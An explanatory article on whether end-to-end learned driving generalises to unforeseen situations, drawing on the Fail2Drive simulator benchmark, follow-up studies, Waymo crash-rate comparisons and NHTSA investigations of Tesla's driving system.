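Uber's rules in Tempe did not cover a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses because nobody had ranked two requirements that could conflict. Failures like these are the main argument for end-to-end learning. Hand-written rules cover only the situations someone foresaw, while a model trained on enough driving might also behave sensibly in others.

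### The dispute over end-to-end learning

In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla wrote that its system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Elon Musk, the chief executive, has argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial networks are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving", according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The current version of Tesla's system is an end-to-end model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026), and Wayve is pursuing the same approach.

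At half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, Tesla's fleet would drive about 75 billion miles a year and encounter a once-in-10-billion-miles situation about seven times. Tesla then has to find those seven recordings, pair each with a good response and give them extra weight in training, because a loss averaged over millions of examples hardly changes if the model gets seven of them wrong. Finding them is hard, as Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying even crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

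Waymo also trains its model end to end, but rejects a purely end-to-end design as too opaque. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye would not count test miles driven with old planning code as evidence that changed code is safe. By that standard, recordings from a large fleet are useful for training but are little evidence that the next version is safe. Each of these companies is defending the design it sells, so independent tests are better evidence than their arguments.

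### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) presents such a test, which runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly tested models on the kinds of scenario they had trained on, so a model could score well by memorising them.

Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of short routes, 219 m long on average. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change that the models have not trained on. For example, a deer might cross the road where a pedestrian normally would. Seven learned models drove the routes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged the results of three runs:

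| Driver | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
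| PlanT 2.0 | Exact data from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average drop for the seven learned models was 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 was the best of them on familiar routes and lost the most.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) using the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that penalises violations:

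| Kind of change | Average drop in the combined score |
|---|---|
| Something the car should ignore, such as roadworks beside the road | 4.4% |
| Something unfamiliar to slow down or stop for, such as an animal | 7.2% |
| Something unfamiliar to steer around | 33.6% |
| A situation that calls for new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | 53.6% |

The models were fairly good at braking for unfamiliar things, but not reliable. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, apparently because deer and zebras, like people, have long, visible legs.

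The worst result came from a large wall across the road. The car only had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove it. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. Most of the walls had a picture of a road printed on them, and SimLingo's planned path continued along the pictured road. The picture cannot fully explain the failures, because TransFuser++ has a laser sensor that measures distances and PlanT 2.0 has no camera. The training data included only obstacles that a car could get past, so it had no examples of a car waiting for one to disappear.

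They did little better with people walking along the lane ahead. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. It can also describe its actions in words, and it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

The 53.6% figure somewhat overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the familiar routes matched to the walls, the blocked roads and the people in the lane were empty roads. The comparison therefore also measures the added difficulty of handling an obstacle.

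The tests with altered construction sites give a cleaner comparison, because both routes contain a construction site. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at normal sites and zero when the team removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ scored 33 at normal sites and zero without the sign. Each model seems to have learned to change lanes in response to one familiar object rather than a blocked lane. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, perhaps because it stood where a cone normally would. Learned behaviour, like a hand-written rule, can therefore be triggered in the wrong situation.

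A few of the recorded failures were mild. When stickers or snow partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases, but the car still stopped, just further from the line than the simulator allows.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. The models are research systems, trained on much less driving than Tesla or Waymo can record. The test shows that learned driving does not automatically extend to new situations, but not how well models would drive after training on far more, and more varied, data.

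### Why the rule-based driver did so well

The rule-based driver lost only 1.8%, but this does not show that rules work in unforeseen situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended an existing program, PDMLite, to deal with these scenarios, partly to check that each one could be solved. The extended program also received perfect information about its surroundings. A fair test would be to run the original PDMLite on the changed routes, but they do not report doing so.

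The result shows that engineers can easily add a situation to a rule-based driver once they know about it. The extended program still succeeded on 97% of the familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 also had exact object positions but still lost 31.8%, so better sensors alone would not fix the learned models.

Hand-written rules can also cover situations that nobody foresaw. The rule "Stop if any solid object fills the lane and there is no way around it" covers trucks, hay bales and walls without naming any of them. Such a rule can be very general if its terms are physical, such as position and size. But the car still has to measure position and size and decide whether an object is solid, which is difficult on a real road.

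### Practice at recovering from mistakes

Further training can reduce the gap. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed Fail2Drive routes from 55% to 66% with training on standard CARLA routes only.

SimLingo was first trained on recordings of good driving, which contain few near-collisions. When it drives by itself, small errors add up and lead it into situations that good drivers rarely get into, so it has learned little about how to handle them. Zhong and colleagues let it drive in the simulator with an expert program ready to take over. In one set of runs the expert took over after a violation, and in another near the last moment when it could still prevent a crash. SimLingo then trained on the expert's responses together with some of its earlier data.

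The expert was PDM-Lite, the same rule-based driver that the Fail2Drive team had extended, so the learned driver was learning from a hand-written program. When PDM-Lite predicted a collision with a moving road user, it mostly braked fully along its planned route, without checking whether braking would prevent the collision. In about 30% of the recorded moments before a takeover, its plan still led to a collision. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave it the options of moving sideways within the permitted lanes or crossing a junction at reduced speed, and tested each option in a short simulation. They also limited its information to what SimLingo's camera could see, because SimLingo could not learn to brake for a car hidden from its camera.

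SimLingo's success rate rose by only 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of familiar scenarios, so practice at recovering seems to help at least as much in new situations. But the improved model still failed on a third of the changed routes.

Some kinds of novelty cause much less trouble. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated driving on the streets and roundabouts of Parma. They report that it then drove reliably on multi-lane highways and on streets that were not in its training data. They credit this partly to its input, a simple overhead map of lanes and vehicles. A simple input cannot be enough by itself, because PlanT 2.0 also receives a clean description of the scene. A more likely reason is that a highway rearranges lanes and cars that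 are familiar from the planner's training, while a wall across the road requires an action that was absent from PlanT 2.0's training data. The test was also easier than driving on a real highway, because the Parma simulator has no sensor noise or hidden objects.

### From Boston to Singapore

A model can also avoid crashes without responding to the people it should avoid. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six learned models on real camera images by erasing a pedestrian from each image and comparing the paths each model planned with and without the person.

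In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have passed within 1 m of where that person went, so the plan should clearly change when the pedestrian is visible. It moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). In another set of images, darkening the picture to look like night shifted the plans two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did.

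Some models still had few simulated collisions because they planned very short paths. DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had, so it rarely reached anyone. It would lose this protection if engineers made it drive at a normal pace.

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues also reported how well such findings carry over from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. They used 88 images from Boston to make seven predictions, which they registered before computing any results for the 148 images from Singapore. Four predictions held, including that the models would rank similarly in both cities by how far they planned to drive and that SimLingo would again collide most often. But only 60% of the measured values stayed within the ranges found in Boston, while the team had predicted more than 70%. A developer could therefore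 use a test in one city to help choose between models, but not to predict how safely the chosen model will drive in another. The cities differ in many other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of switching sides of the road.

The 1.9% probably understates how well the models would drive on a road. They planned from recorded moments and never drove, so a model that would have reacted a second later got no credit. The recorded car was usually standing still, but the team often entered its speed as 4 or 8 m/s, which may have given the models contradictory information. SimLingo had also been trained only in simulation. Still, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 on a measure of how much safer a plan becomes when the driver can see the pedestrian, while no model scored above 0.10.

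### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo compares its crashes of a given type per driverless mile with a rate for human drivers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 version in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles. In the company's later figures, its cars' crash rate is also well below the human rate. This is the best evidence that a largely learned driver can do better than people on average, though it depends on Waymo's own data and on the choice of human rate.

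Comparisons with human drivers make Waymo look worse than it is because the company counts any contact, while a person who scrapes a bumper may never report it. The comparison is fairer for serious crashes, which are hard to leave unreported. Other differences favour Waymo. It can withdraw its cars during a storm that many people would drive home through. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a fleet can beat that average without matching a sober, attentive driver.

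Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data shows that its crash rate per mile fell. The analysis is a useful outside check on the trend, but it compares Waymo with its own past rather than with human drivers.

None of these figures can settle the dispute over end-to-end learning, because they also depend on the path-checking layer, the remote staff and the restrictions on where the cars can drive.

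### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance and relying on cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of this system in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall.

By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

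At least part of the warning system appears to be learned. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the training data behind two versions of the system, and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

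Excluding fog from the system's operational design domain (ODD) would not help while the car fails to detect it, though radar could give a guard a separate source of information. Tesla has advertised the system as not limited to "specific conditions", so drivers have to guess where it stops working.

### Tesla at traffic signals

A second investigation concerns traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light. Other Teslas moved into oncoming lanes, sometimes with little warning to the driver. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports at least 80 violations by December 2025. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another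 partial extension in March 2026, when Tesla had not yet given the agency some of its answers.

"Do not enter on red" is one of the simplest driving rules, but whether a guard could have enforced it depends on what went wrong. Some cars apparently stopped for the red light and then drove on, and a guard could have held them there if the system still recognised the light as red. But some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong signal, and a guard relying on the same perception would have let those cars through.

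Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. NHTSA does not describe the repair, which could range from new training examples to a special case for that junction. Either way, Tesla still has to repair its system one case at a time, even with end-to-end learning.

Tesla's robotaxis face a similar complaint. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) describes a petition based on three videos and four listed incidents, none of which involved a crash. A speed cap could prevent such speeding if the car can determine when a school zone is active.

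The investigations cannot show how often Tesla's system fails, because drivers do not report every incident and often intervene in time. They also do not show that learned driving is worse than hand-written driving. Waymo's more structured system has repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. Tesla's may have done the same on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove through a closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the driving system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on.

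### How a low average can hide repeated failures

If situations of type i come up fᵢ times per million miles, and the car crashes in a share pᵢ of them, then

crashes per million miles = Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢ

Common situations dominate this sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash four times per million miles in ordinary driving and a robotaxi fleet crashes once. Both also meet one closed lane per million miles, where people crash 0.1% of the time and the fleet 10% of the time. The totals are

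people: 4 + 1 × 0.001 ≈ 4.0

fleet: 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1

The fleet has 73% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but it is 100 times as likely to crash at a closed lane. If it drives 17 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in spring 2026, it will have a closed-lane crash every two or three weeks. News reports of repeated closed-lane crashes and the company's claim to be safer than people would both be accurate.

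The low average also holds only for that mix of situations. If the fleet moves with the same software to a city with 50 closed lanes per million miles, its rate rises to 6 while the human rate barely changes, making the fleet more dangerous than human drivers.

A crash rate also leaves out mistakes that happen to cause no harm. Waymo's November recall followed cases in which its cars entered closed lanes. These cases endangered road workers but did not add to the crash rate, so a regulator who looked only at crashes would have had to wait until someone was hurt.

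A regulator therefore needs both kinds of evidence. The average is the better guide to whether a fleet makes the roads safer overall, while repeated failures show which roads or conditions to exclude until the company fixes those failures. California took roughly this approach when it banned Waymo from freeways but let it continue on surface streets.
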